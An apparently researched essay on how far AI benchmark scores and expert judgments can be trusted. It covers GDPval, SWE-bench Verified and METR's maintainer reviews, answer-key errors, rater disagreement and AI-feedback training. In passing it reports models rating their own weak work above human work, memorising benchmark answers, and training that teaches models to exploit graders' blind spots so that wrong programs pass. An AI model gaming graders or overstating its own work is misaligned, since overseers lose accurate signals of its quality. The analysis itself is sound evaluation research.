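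Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's charts to learn from but still produced a graph cluttered with too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task made a simple, clean one. In November, Hong found that models doing research reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, so a developer who used the same models as graders would probably have missed much of the gap between the two.

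Models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level Epoch would expect of a contractor, though not of an employee. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The averages therefore leave out a task at which AI had already succeeded.

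A model that scores 65% may have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones, so it isn't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job. Even a model with a very high score can fail to finish many tasks. If a model meets each of a task's 15 criteria 95% of the time, independently of the others, its average score is 95%, but it meets all 15 only 46% of the time (0.95^15). Small improvements near the top of the scale can therefore make a large difference to how much work a company can hand over to the model.

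*Benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that benchmarks would overstate ability even if every answer key were perfect, because they contain too many of the tasks that models are best at. A task is easy to turn into a benchmark when a program can check the result. Those are often tasks on which a model can also check its own progress, and on which developers can train it by reinforcement learning. The post has only anecdotal evidence that models do worse on manually graded tasks, but Epoch's results are consistent with that claim.

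### GDPval: blind comparison by practitioners

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, covers far more of the economy. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and engineers, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours and produces something like a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other practitioners in the same occupation compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. OpenAI reports the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

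| Model | Reported | Won or tied against a professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

Practitioners did the grading, so this is a real gain by expert judgment, and a very large one for seven months. It is the strongest evidence that benchmark progress does not vanish when professionals judge the work.

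Counting ties as successes makes the model look better, since two equally good professionals whose work tied 10% of the time would each "win or tie" 55% of comparisons. OpenAI also ran the test on its own products, and blinding is imperfect if graders recognise a model's style. Presentation counted for something too. Opus 4.1, which stood out for formatting and layout, won more often than GPT-5, which stood out for accuracy. Layout is part of the job when the product is a slide deck, but GPT-5's lower score does not mean it knew less.

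OpenAI also built an automated grader to predict the practitioners' verdicts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, and they agreed with one another 71% of the time. If there had been no ties and each side had won half the comparisons, those rates would correspond to kappas of 0.32 and 0.42. The grader comes fairly close to a single practitioner at predicting another's verdict, but even one practitioner's verdict is only a rough guide to another's. OpenAI described the grader as less reliable than the experts and did not use it to replace them.

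GPT-5.5 matched professionals in most GDPval comparisons, while its successors failed every task in Epoch's test. Both results can hold because the tests set different standards. A model can beat a professional's attempt without producing something an employer would accept unchanged, because the professional's attempt may have faults too. GDPval also gives the model a full description of the task and the files it needs, while Epoch's models had to work out much more for themselves. Models evidently do better when someone has already defined the problem, and defining it is a large part of many jobs.

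### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index makes much the same comparison as GDPval, but on larger and messier work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale gave AI agents 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with one that a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

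In October 2025 the best agent's rate was 2.5%. GPT-5 reached 1.7%, although practitioners had rated its work equal to or better than a professional's on 39% of GDPval's tasks. Evaluators most often complained of poor quality (45.6% of failures) and incomplete or malformed work (35.7%). Many of the projects needed video, sound or 3D models, which language models handled badly, so the gap between 39% and 1.7% comes partly from the choice of work. Both figures came from people comparing AI work with a professional's, so even an expert-graded score may not carry over to another kind of job.

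The gain since then has been real. The Center for AI Safety says the newest models automate substantially more of these projects than their predecessors did.

### Code that passes its tests

Software offers the cleanest comparison between automated tests and a specialist's judgment, because both can be applied to the same piece of work. The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a written report of a fault and the code as it stood before someone fixed it, and has to produce its own fix. A program then runs tests that failed before the original fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass.

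A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, look for more than passing tests because they have to maintain the code afterwards. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large projects. The agent passed the tests 38% of the time. METR also checked changes by hand for missing or incorrect core functionality, too few tests, missing documentation, breaches of the project's formatting rules, and other code quality problems. None of the changes it examined was ready to merge, but the agent had often got the main function right, so its work had some value as a draft.

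In 2026 METR asked four maintainers of the projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) Some of the rejected changes had poor code quality, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not properly fix the fault.

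Maintainers can be inconsistent or fussy, so METR also had them review human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, to measure how often they reject good work. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 50 of 100 problems and maintainers would merge its changes on 20, a raw merge rate of 20%. If they also approve only 80% of the accepted human changes, the agent's corrected merge rate is 20 / 0.8 = 25%, half its test score. METR's estimate of one half already includes an adjustment of this sort, so strict reviewers do not explain the gap.

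Half of the gain is still substantial. The agents in the study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and maintainers would have accepted many of their changes without alteration. METR does not treat the result as a fixed limit on what the agents can do, because they had no chance to revise their work after comments, as a human developer would. It also found signs that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, though it considers this evidence weaker. If they were, part of each year's progress on the benchmark was only apparent.

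### Tests that reject correct code

Test suites also reject some correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using a benchmark it had helped create. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. They found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that would reject working solutions.

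Most of the faulty tests fell into two groups. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the bug report never mentions. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the report did not mention. A competent programmer working from the report alone could pass such tests only by luck.

The audited problems were the hard ones, so the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems among the 138 audited are already 16% of the full 500. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% were flawed. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before.

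Some models may have passed the faulty tests because they had seen the answers. The problems come from public projects, and OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce some original fixes or details of the problem descriptions from memory. A model that remembers the required function name passes a test that an equally good programmer who hasn't seen the name fails. For scores around 80%, a gain of a few points could reflect better memory as easily as better programming. Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, from September 2026, lists both faulty tests and memorized answers as problems.

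The two kinds of error do not cancel out. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60 problems out of 100, and maintainers would merge 30 of those fixes. It also fails 12 problems because of faulty tests, and half of those fixes were good enough to merge. The agent has then done acceptable work on 36 problems, so its score of 60 is still much too high. Repairing the faulty tests would raise the score further, since faulty tests only make the suite stricter about the wrong things. A better test suite would also have to check what maintainers care about.

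### Grading for what a maintainer would accept

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to build such a benchmark. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that models have shown they can write correct code, and that the open question is whether they can write good code. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent works alone on one real problem from an open-source project. Its change must pass tests it has not seen and satisfy a rubric written by maintainers, which covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, clean builds and style, and the project's own conventions.

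FrontierCode 2.0 came out on 27 October 2026. When Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 in November, it reported that the model scored 49.1%, the highest in its comparison. About a year earlier, the best models were scoring close to 80% on SWE-bench Verified. The difference doesn't show how much of the earlier gain was only apparent, because FrontierCode has harder problems as well as a stricter grader, and both lower the score. Only a comparison like METR's, in which tests and maintainers judge the same changes, can separate the two effects.

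A written rubric is cheaper than asking maintainers to review every change by every new model, but it covers only the objections they thought of beforehand. A model trained against it could learn to satisfy every item and still write code that a maintainer would reject, much as the model in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned to write programs that passed two easy tests. Epoch's review of FrontierCode 1.1 rated it "Not enough info". Cognition also has a commercial interest in how buyers judge coding agents. If maintainers who did not write the rubric reviewed a random sample of the passing changes, the results would show how often they would merge code that FrontierCode counts as "mergeable".

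## How reliable is expert judgment as the standard?

METR measured how often maintainers reject good code before it treated their verdicts as a standard. Other experts' judgments need similar scrutiny. Experts make mistakes and disagree with one another, and some questions, such as which of two stories is better written, may have no right answer. Careful checking can remove mistakes and discussion can settle many disagreements, but neither can produce a right answer when experts differ only in taste.

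### Mistakes in answer keys

Answer keys also depend on the judgment of the people who write them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 very difficult questions from subject experts to test the strongest models. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tried its agent on the chemistry and biology questions and noticed that some official answers looked wrong. It then checked the answers against published research, using both human experts and AI. About 29% were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

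The benchmark's organisers ran their own check on questions of this kind and estimated an error rate of 18%. The rate rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as doubtful, so the two audits may differ mainly in how they counted errors. Scale AI, which built the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety, also offered rewards for reports of major errors. Wrong answer keys, like the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, lower even a perfect model's score. If the 18% estimate is right, a perfect model would score about 82% on these questions.

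FutureHouse blames the way the benchmark rewarded questions that AI models could not answer. A question with a wrong answer key will almost always pass that filter. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models correctly answer 70% of the sound ones. The filter then removes 665 of the 950 sound questions and keeps nearly all of the 50 flawed ones. This raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to about 15%, with no change in how carefully the experts work.

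Some other audits have found fewer errors. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), which tests models on classical Islamic scholarship, used model results on a draft version to pick 462 suspicious questions for a panel of experts to reassess. The experts corrected 112 of them, or 3.2% of the whole set. Nobody rechecked the other 3,000 or so questions, so 3.2% is a minimum. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used a similar method on published statistics exams, reviewing every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. Two of the 25 multiple-choice keys in a high-school exam were wrong, one because of a mix-up between simple random sampling and stratified sampling.

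Screening with models takes little effort, but it only finds mistakes where the models disagree with the key, so it tends to raise models' scores. If the models share the expert's misconception, nobody looks at the question again. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of mathematics questions, used a check that doesn't depend on models. Contributors had to write out a full solution to each of their questions, and several found a mistake in their original answer while doing so.

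### Experts who disagree with themselves

Experts can also judge the same work differently at different times. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine professionals, three from language technology and six from the IT industry, who had scored business proposals based on patents. About three months later, they scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same. The rest changed by just one point, with 25% falling and 37.5% rising. These percentages are all multiples of 12.5%, so the sample may have been as small as eight scores.

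Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to write down their criteria, then tried to teach a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict each expert's scores. For seven of the nine experts, the model did worse with the written criteria than with only a description of the expert's background. Experts may be unable to put all of their judgment into words. They also wrote the criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising. Or the training technique, which edits the model's stored knowledge, may handle long descriptions badly.

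The model matched the experts' exact scores about a third of the time on technical validity, market size and specificity, but less than 10% of the time on competitive advantage, need and innovativeness. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the outside knowledge and values that judging the last three requires, but judging market size takes outside knowledge too. The model's 4% accuracy on innovativeness is also worse than random guessing on any scale with fewer than 25 points, so the model was probably consistently too generous or too harsh. The scores on these qualities are therefore weaker evidence about the experts than Lin and colleagues suggest.

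More broadly, they argue that disagreement between experts isn't always noise. One investor may care most about technical risk and another about market size, and both can be reasonable.

### How much discussion can settle

Some disagreements come from haste or misreading, and discussion can resolve those. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of short argumentative texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Nobody can look up the right answers on these subjects, so raters scored how well each critique attacked its text, on a scale from 0 to 1. People who disagree about a conclusion may still agree about whether an argument for it works.

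One text claims to derive a moral duty from plain facts. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters scored this critique 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what the aunt believes. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, and the raters gave scores between 0.95 and 1 to a critique that pointed this out. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9.

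Four raters separately scored the same 52 critiques on a scale from 0 to 1, and two others scored some of them. They then discussed their ratings for seven to eight hours over two meetings, under instructions to change a rating only because of the arguments, not because others disagreed. Before the discussion, individual raters were on average 0.08 to 0.13 away from the group's final average. Afterwards, they were 0.06 to 0.07 away. They narrowed nearly all of the large disagreements to 0.3 or less, though 0.3 is still a wide gap on this scale.

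Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters kept finding each other's interpretation of the text implausible. In the other two, they disagreed about how convincing an imagined example was and whether the original text had already taken the critique's point into account.

Meetings like these take a lot of time. Four people talking for seven and a half hours use 30 hours of expert time, or about 35 minutes per critique, on top of the 5 to 15 minutes each person needs to rate a short critique the first time. Raters may get much of the same benefit by rechecking their own work. Cooper, the main rater, went back over most of her ratings before the meetings, and her average distance from the final consensus fell from 0.12 to 0.08. Her own ratings are part of that consensus, so she looks slightly closer to it than she otherwise would.

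The group also worked together on the project and shared a rubric, so its agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have reached different results.

### Fiction, where there may be no right answer

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, studied a question that may have no right answer, even for experts. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. The writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as a prompt. In a second condition, they fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of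 30 living authors.

Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written one and, in a separate task, the one closer to the author's style, for which they were also shown the author's own passage. The 28 writers served as expert readers but never judged their own work, and three of them judged each pair. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees, recruited on the crowd platform Prolific, and 19 or 21 of them judged each pair. All readers had to explain their choices. The study produced 10,920 judgments.

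Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which here divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. A ratio of 1 means no preference. The ratio can make a preference look larger than it is. For example, if readers pick the AI 58% of the time, the odds are 0.58/0.42 = 1.38 for the AI and 0.42/0.58 = 0.72 for the human, so the ratio is about 1.9. The share of readers choosing the AI is √OR / (1 + √OR), where OR is the odds ratio. This formula reproduces the percentages they give for the fine-tuned models, and the table uses it throughout.

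| Question and type of AI | Writers: odds ratio (AI share) | General readers: odds ratio (AI share) | Kappa among writers | Kappa among general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted AI | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Better written, fine-tuned AI | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Closer in style, prompted AI | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Closer in style, fine-tuned AI | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) | 0.54 | 0.26 |

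The writers strongly preferred human prose to that of the prompted models, while the general readers leaned towards the AI prose. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI prose, the general readers by a wider margin. *Can Good Writing Be Generative* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) gives higher figures for the writers, who preferred the human text 82.7% of the time before fine-tuning and the AI text 62% of the time afterwards. These percentages match 124 of 150 pairs and 56 of 90, so they are probably based on the majority verdict on each pair.

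The general readers' choices probably don't show that they were wrong about the quality of the prompted models' writing. The 131 general readers in the 2026 study mostly praised flow, organisation and clarity, while the writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. A reader who finds a passage easier to follow isn't mistaken about that. The general readers also hardly agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.08), so their 57% is an average of very different choices.

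Careless clicking is an unlikely explanation for such low agreement. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, and careless readers would not have moved from 51% to 80% on the question of style once fine-tuning made the AI a better mimic.

Style is closer to a matter of fact, because readers could compare both passages with the real author's writing. On style, the general readers saw no difference between prompted AI and human writers, while the expert judges saw a large one and agreed on it fairly well. The experts had probably noticed something the general readers missed.

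The writers were not a neutral standard either. An AI-detection program classified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more detectable a prompted passage was, the less the writers liked it. Clichés accounted for only about 16% of that effect, so some writers may have recognised passages as AI-written and marked them down for being AI. The writers were also comparing the AI's work with that of people trained in similar programmes, and that shared training may explain part of their agreement.

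Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers. Some questioned their own criteria for good writing when they learned that they had preferred an AI's work. That reaction would make little sense if the question had a checkable answer.

Whether the prompted models' lead was only apparent therefore depends on whom the writing is for. A literary magazine would have good reason to follow the writers' judgment, while a publisher selling to the general public would not. The fine-tuned models led by both standards, but that result rests on only 30 AI passages, each compared with three human ones. Short passages also can't show whether a model could write a good novel.

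### Who counts as an expert?

Chakrabarty and colleagues chose their experts by their training. On crowd platforms, workers can often claim expertise themselves, and Hartmann (2026) tested how reliable such claims are in *Who is the Pronoun Pro*. People read Reddit comments containing the word "they" and decided whether it referred to a group, an unspecified person (as in "any expert worth their salt") or one particular person. Hartmann and a colleague had agreed closely on the answer key for the 174 comments (a kappa of 0.83).

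| Raters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prolific workers who claimed expertise in English language | 68.5% |
| Prolific workers who did not | 69.0% |
| Local students who had done well in linguistics classes | 80.8% |
| Majority vote of the students and the self-declared experts | 86.2% |

Prolific raters who claimed expertise did no better than those who didn't. Hartmann suspects that Prolific's category, "English language", did not make clear that it meant linguistics. The local students did better even though English was their second language. But there were only seven of them, and the difference was not statistically significant. A short test with known answers would probably identify good raters more reliably than a profile setting.

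Even a real expert may have the wrong specialty for the task. In *Thomson*, a report on an AI model for professional work from the information company Thomson Reuters, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) warn that skill in cardiology doesn't guarantee skill in radiology or oncology. The same holds for tax and securities law. They recommend matching experts to the narrow subject before a study starts, because a mismatch later causes disagreements that discussion can't resolve.

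### How to make a panel more reliable

Psychiatrists faced this problem half a century ago. *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) describes a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists disagreed after watching the same videotaped interviews. Psychiatrists responded with explicit diagnostic criteria and structured interviews.

Thomson Reuters now uses a similar approach when specialists label data for AI. Staff draft a guideline and check it for common faults, such as vague definitions and missing edge cases. Experts then label a small calibration batch chosen to include difficult items. They work independently before they discuss their answers, because agreement means much less once people have heard a colleague's view. Staff revise the guideline, and the experts label the full set. Only the disputed items go back for discussion,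 and a neutral expert decides any that two people can't settle, since otherwise the more stubborn person might prevail.

*ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, used such a process. Two people separately labelled the same conversations, using a guideline that experts had revised. Their kappa, weighted to give partial credit for near misses, was 0.75 on logic and 0.71 on realism before the experts settled the remaining disputes. Two new labellers later applied the finished version to 30 conversations, and their agreement was 0.90 and 0.78, so the guideline seems to have worked for people who had not helped develop it.

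A guideline can also make people agree on a mistake. Hartmann's instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but another rule implied they were generic. Many participants followed the second rule and lost marks, and Hartmann later revised the categories. If every participant had obeyed the first rule, agreement would have been higher and the inconsistency harder to spot.

Calibration mainly corrects for some raters being stricter than others. Lin tested this on language models by having 880 model raters screen the same 189 people for depression, based on interviews. On average, two reasonably accurate raters disagreed on 40% of the people. Adjusting each rater's threshold using the questionnaire results of 40 people halved the disagreement to 20%. The remaining disagreement was mostly about which people were depressed, which no change in strictness could settle. Human panels probably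 have both kinds of disagreement, though Lin did not test them.

Panels of specialists still split often. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys checked AI answers against 341 rubric items, and on average each agreed with the panel's majority on 83.4% of them (a kappa of 0.644). Each attorney's own vote counts towards the majority, which raises this figure. On a pass-or-fail item, at least two of the three always match the majority, so a panel that split on every item would still average 67%. If all three marked every item pass or fail, an average of 83.4% means they were unanimous on only about half of the items.

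### What expert agreement allows one to ask of a cheap rater

Expert disagreement limits how well any other rater can appear to do. Suppose two experts choose the same one of two answers with probability A. The best possible rater would always pick the answer that most experts prefer. How often this rater agrees with a single expert depends on how the experts' disagreement is spread across questions.

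Suppose two experts agree with each other a share A of the time. If experts are unanimous on some questions and evenly split on the rest, the best possible rater also matches an expert A of the time. If every question is equally contested, with a share q of experts preferring the majority answer, then A = q² + (1 − q)², and the best possible rater matches an expert q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2 of the time. Any other mixture of questions gives a match rate between these two.

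| Two experts agree | Best possible agreement with one expert |
|---|---|
| 60% | 60% to 72% |
| 75% | 75% to 85% |
| 90% | 90% to 95% |

The dietitians in Szymanski and colleagues' study agreed with one another 75% of the time, so the most agreement GPT-4 could be expected to reach with them was between 75% and 85%. Its actual agreement of 64% was therefore 11 to 21 points short of the maximum, not the 36 points implied by comparing it with 100%. If a cheap rater scores well above the expected range for its task, the most likely explanations are a small sample or prior access to the experts' answers.

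A study with only one expert can't establish this range. *Adapt or Calibrate* (2026) had three model judges regrade 200 answers about medical images that one person had already marked. The three judges agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.85). Where a judge and the person differed, the paper calls the judge "differently calibrated rather than demonstrably wrong", because there was no third opinion to settle the disagreement.

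## When do gains from cheap feedback hold up under expert review?

Experts disagree and make mistakes, so a cheap rater can be useful without being perfect. Several experiments suggest that cheap raters can do much of the work of expensive ones, and also show when this is likely to fail.

### The case for cheap feedback

Google researchers tested whether a model could replace the human raters in RLHF, a method known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 on people's comparisons of answers, and separately on comparisons made by a much larger PaLM 2. The larger model read each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the verdicts to offset its tendency to favour one position. Human evaluators then judged the results:

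| Task and measure | Starting model | Trained on people's comparisons | Trained on a model's comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies, preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

When evaluators compared the two trained models directly, they had no significant preference on summaries or helpfulness, though AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Some of the gain on summaries came from length. Adjusting for it cut the trained models' win rates against the starting model from 73% and 71% to 61% and 59%, so both still beat it.

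The cheaper labels did not have to match human labels very closely. A reward model trained on them correctly predicted people's choices between summaries 74% of the time, compared with 79% for one trained on human labels, yet the final models trained with the two reward models did equally well.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, used simulated raters to compare training methods. They built 13 raters from OpenAI models and various prompts. Together, these raters agreed with the majority of three crowd workers on 65% of comparisons, while one additional crowd worker agreed with that majority on 66%. They then ranked eleven systems by simulated feedback and by human feedback, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation fell to 0.94 when they left out the systems they had not trained themselves, some of which were far better or worse than the rest. Raters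 who often disagree about individual answers can therefore still identify the better training method.

Both experiments compared one kind of cheap feedback with another. Lee and colleagues wrote that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law. The crowd workers in AlpacaFarm also produced a suspicious result. They preferred a 7-billion-parameter model trained on their own choices to an OpenAI reference model 55% of the time, but preferred ChatGPT to the same reference model only 53% of the time. Dubois and colleagues attribute this to a length limit on ChatGPT's answers, since the workers liked longer ones.

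Fact-checking allows a comparison beyond raters' preferences. For *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a checker called SAFE, which splits an answer into single facts, runs Google searches on each one and judges it from the results. On about 16,000 facts, SAFE agreed with crowd workers 72% of the time and cost less than a twentieth as much. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. If SAFE and the crowd were both right whenever they agreed, SAFE's accuracy would be about 93% and the crowd's at most 79%. The true figures are probably lower, because SAFE and the crowd may have made some of the same mistakes.

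### Easy labels for hard tasks

Cheap labels may also help with tasks that the raters cannot do themselves. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. They measured the share of the possible improvement that easy questions provided:

(E − U) / (H − U).

U, E and H are a model's accuracy on hard questions with no training examples, after easy examples and after hard examples, respectively. If U is 50%, E is 58% and H is 60%, the easy examples have recovered 80% of the gap between U and H.

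The questions covered science, general knowledge and maths, and measures of hardness included school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap, even with eight or ten examples in its prompt. Raters who can mark high-school physics may therefore be able to improve a model's college physics.

Easy labels can even be a better buy than hard ones. When hard questions cost twice as much to label, spending the same budget on easy ones gave better results on the hard test more often than not. On high-school and college science questions, easy labels also gave better results when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. But Hase and colleagues simulated these errors. Real raters often choose the same tempting wrong answers, which could do more harm.

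Hase and colleagues think the examples bring out knowledge the model already has. That would also help explain why task-specific imitation raised LLaMA's score on factual questions in 2023. But easy labels cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. On college science questions, the share recovered fell from 74% with eighth-grade training questions to 57% with third-grade ones. The models may also have seen some test questions during pre-training, and the study did not include problems that nobody can reliably solve.

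### When approval and quality rise together

Suppose each output is either right or wrong by an expert's standard. Let c be the share of a model's outputs that are right, t the share of right outputs that raters accept, and f the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that they accept. The model's approval rate is then

A = c·t + (1 − c)·f.

If training changes c and f but leaves t alone, approval changes by

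A₂ − A₁ = (c₂ − c₁)(t − f₁) + (1 − c₂)(f₂ − f₁).

Approval can rise because outputs get better or because raters accept more of the wrong ones. Suppose half of a model's outputs are right, and raters accept 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, so approval is 60%. Approval rises to 69% if training makes 65% of the outputs right. It also rises to 69% if half are still right but raters accept 48% of the wrong ones. Wen and colleagues measured a rise of about 18 percentage points in the share of wrong programs that raters accepted.

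According to the formula, cheap feedback should hold up only if raters accept right outputs much more often than wrong ones. To do that, they must be able to check an answer, have the information to do so, and apply criteria that experts would endorse. Training must also stop before the model learns to exploit the raters' blind spots, or f will rise. These conditions don't matter if the developer only wants to please the raters.

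### Answers the rater can check

Lee and colleagues' evaluators could check a summary by reading the Reddit post. One summary said the writer was 20, a mistake any careful reader could find because the post did not mention the writer's age.

Even specialists may be unable to check a long research report. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written reports in their own fields, where each had published a peer-reviewed paper. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the others, and most of these contained a planted error, such as a misattributed citation or an overgeneralisation.

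The specialists judged only 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of them contained planted errors, so the specialists evidently accepted many false claims. They had relevant knowledge and would lose part of their pay if they did badly on the hidden claims, but a difficult claim can take hours to check. Hiring experts is therefore not enough if they lack the time to check each answer.

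### Evidence the rater needs

Finding the evidence can be harder than judging it. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had three professional annotators check 1,913 claims from chatbots' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. When two other annotators rechecked 50 claims with the deciding passage in front of them, their labels and the original ones all agreed on 94%.

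Models that read the right passage also did better than models that had to find the relevant content in longer or multiple sources. The gap between the best and worst models tripled when they had to pick the source themselves. All six models did worse on claims that directly answered the question, such as whether ambulances are free in Japan, than on supporting details. Only a quarter of the claims were direct answers, so the weakness was hard to see in the average score.

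SAFE has this problem on research reports, where the evidence for a claim is often spread across several papers. On Huang and colleagues' test, it judged 55.9% of the claims correctly and recognised only 41% of the supported ones. Their own checker, which searches for whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them, reached 83.4% with the same underlying model, GPT-4.1, at about $1.16 per claim. The comparison somewhat favours their checker, because experts had revised the test's labels after reading the checker's arguments. Even so, the gap is large, and the repaired RLHF experiment also improved once the model and its reward model could read the full stories.

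### Criteria written by experts

In OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), physicians decide what a good answer contains, and a model grades the answers. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed the benchmark's 5,000 health conversations with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Each conversation has its own list of criteria, with positive points for useful content and negative points for errors or safety risks. The model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the answer's score is its total points divided by the most positive points available.

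OpenAI checked the grader against physicians who had marked 29,511 answers using 34 shared criteria. It measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages how well the grader recognises criteria that an answer met and criteria that it missed. A perfect grader scores 1, and coin flips score about 0.5 or less. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 0.707 when it repeated the check on a sample of 3,000.

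Interpreting that score requires knowing how well physicians agree with each other. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan. Two physicians who marked the same answers agreed at 0.756. Nine automatic graders scored between 0.795 and 0.851 against the final verdicts the physicians reached after discussing their disagreements. These higher scores don't show that the graders are better than a physician, because a verdict reached after discussion is easier to match than one person's. OpenAI's grader, at 0.709, falls a little short of the physicians' 0.756, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different answers and criteria.

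Specific criteria account for much of this success. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared a judge of personal health advice with six clinical experts. Replacing the judge's general principles with detailed yes-or-no questions raised its kappa with the experts from 0.431 to 0.787. When Szymanski and colleagues simply asked GPT-4 to act as an expert, its agreement with dietitians was much weaker.

Criteria that are right in one place can be wrong in another. In one HealthBench conversation, written in Brazilian Portuguese, a user describes acute chest pain. Hisada and colleagues translated it into Japanese and collected 54 answers from 18 models. Under the translated criteria, none earned the points for telling the user to call an ambulance, because the criteria required Brazil's emergency numbers. After physicians changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 earned them. The score of one answer by Claude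 Opus 5.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.84 once the physicians had adapted all the criteria.

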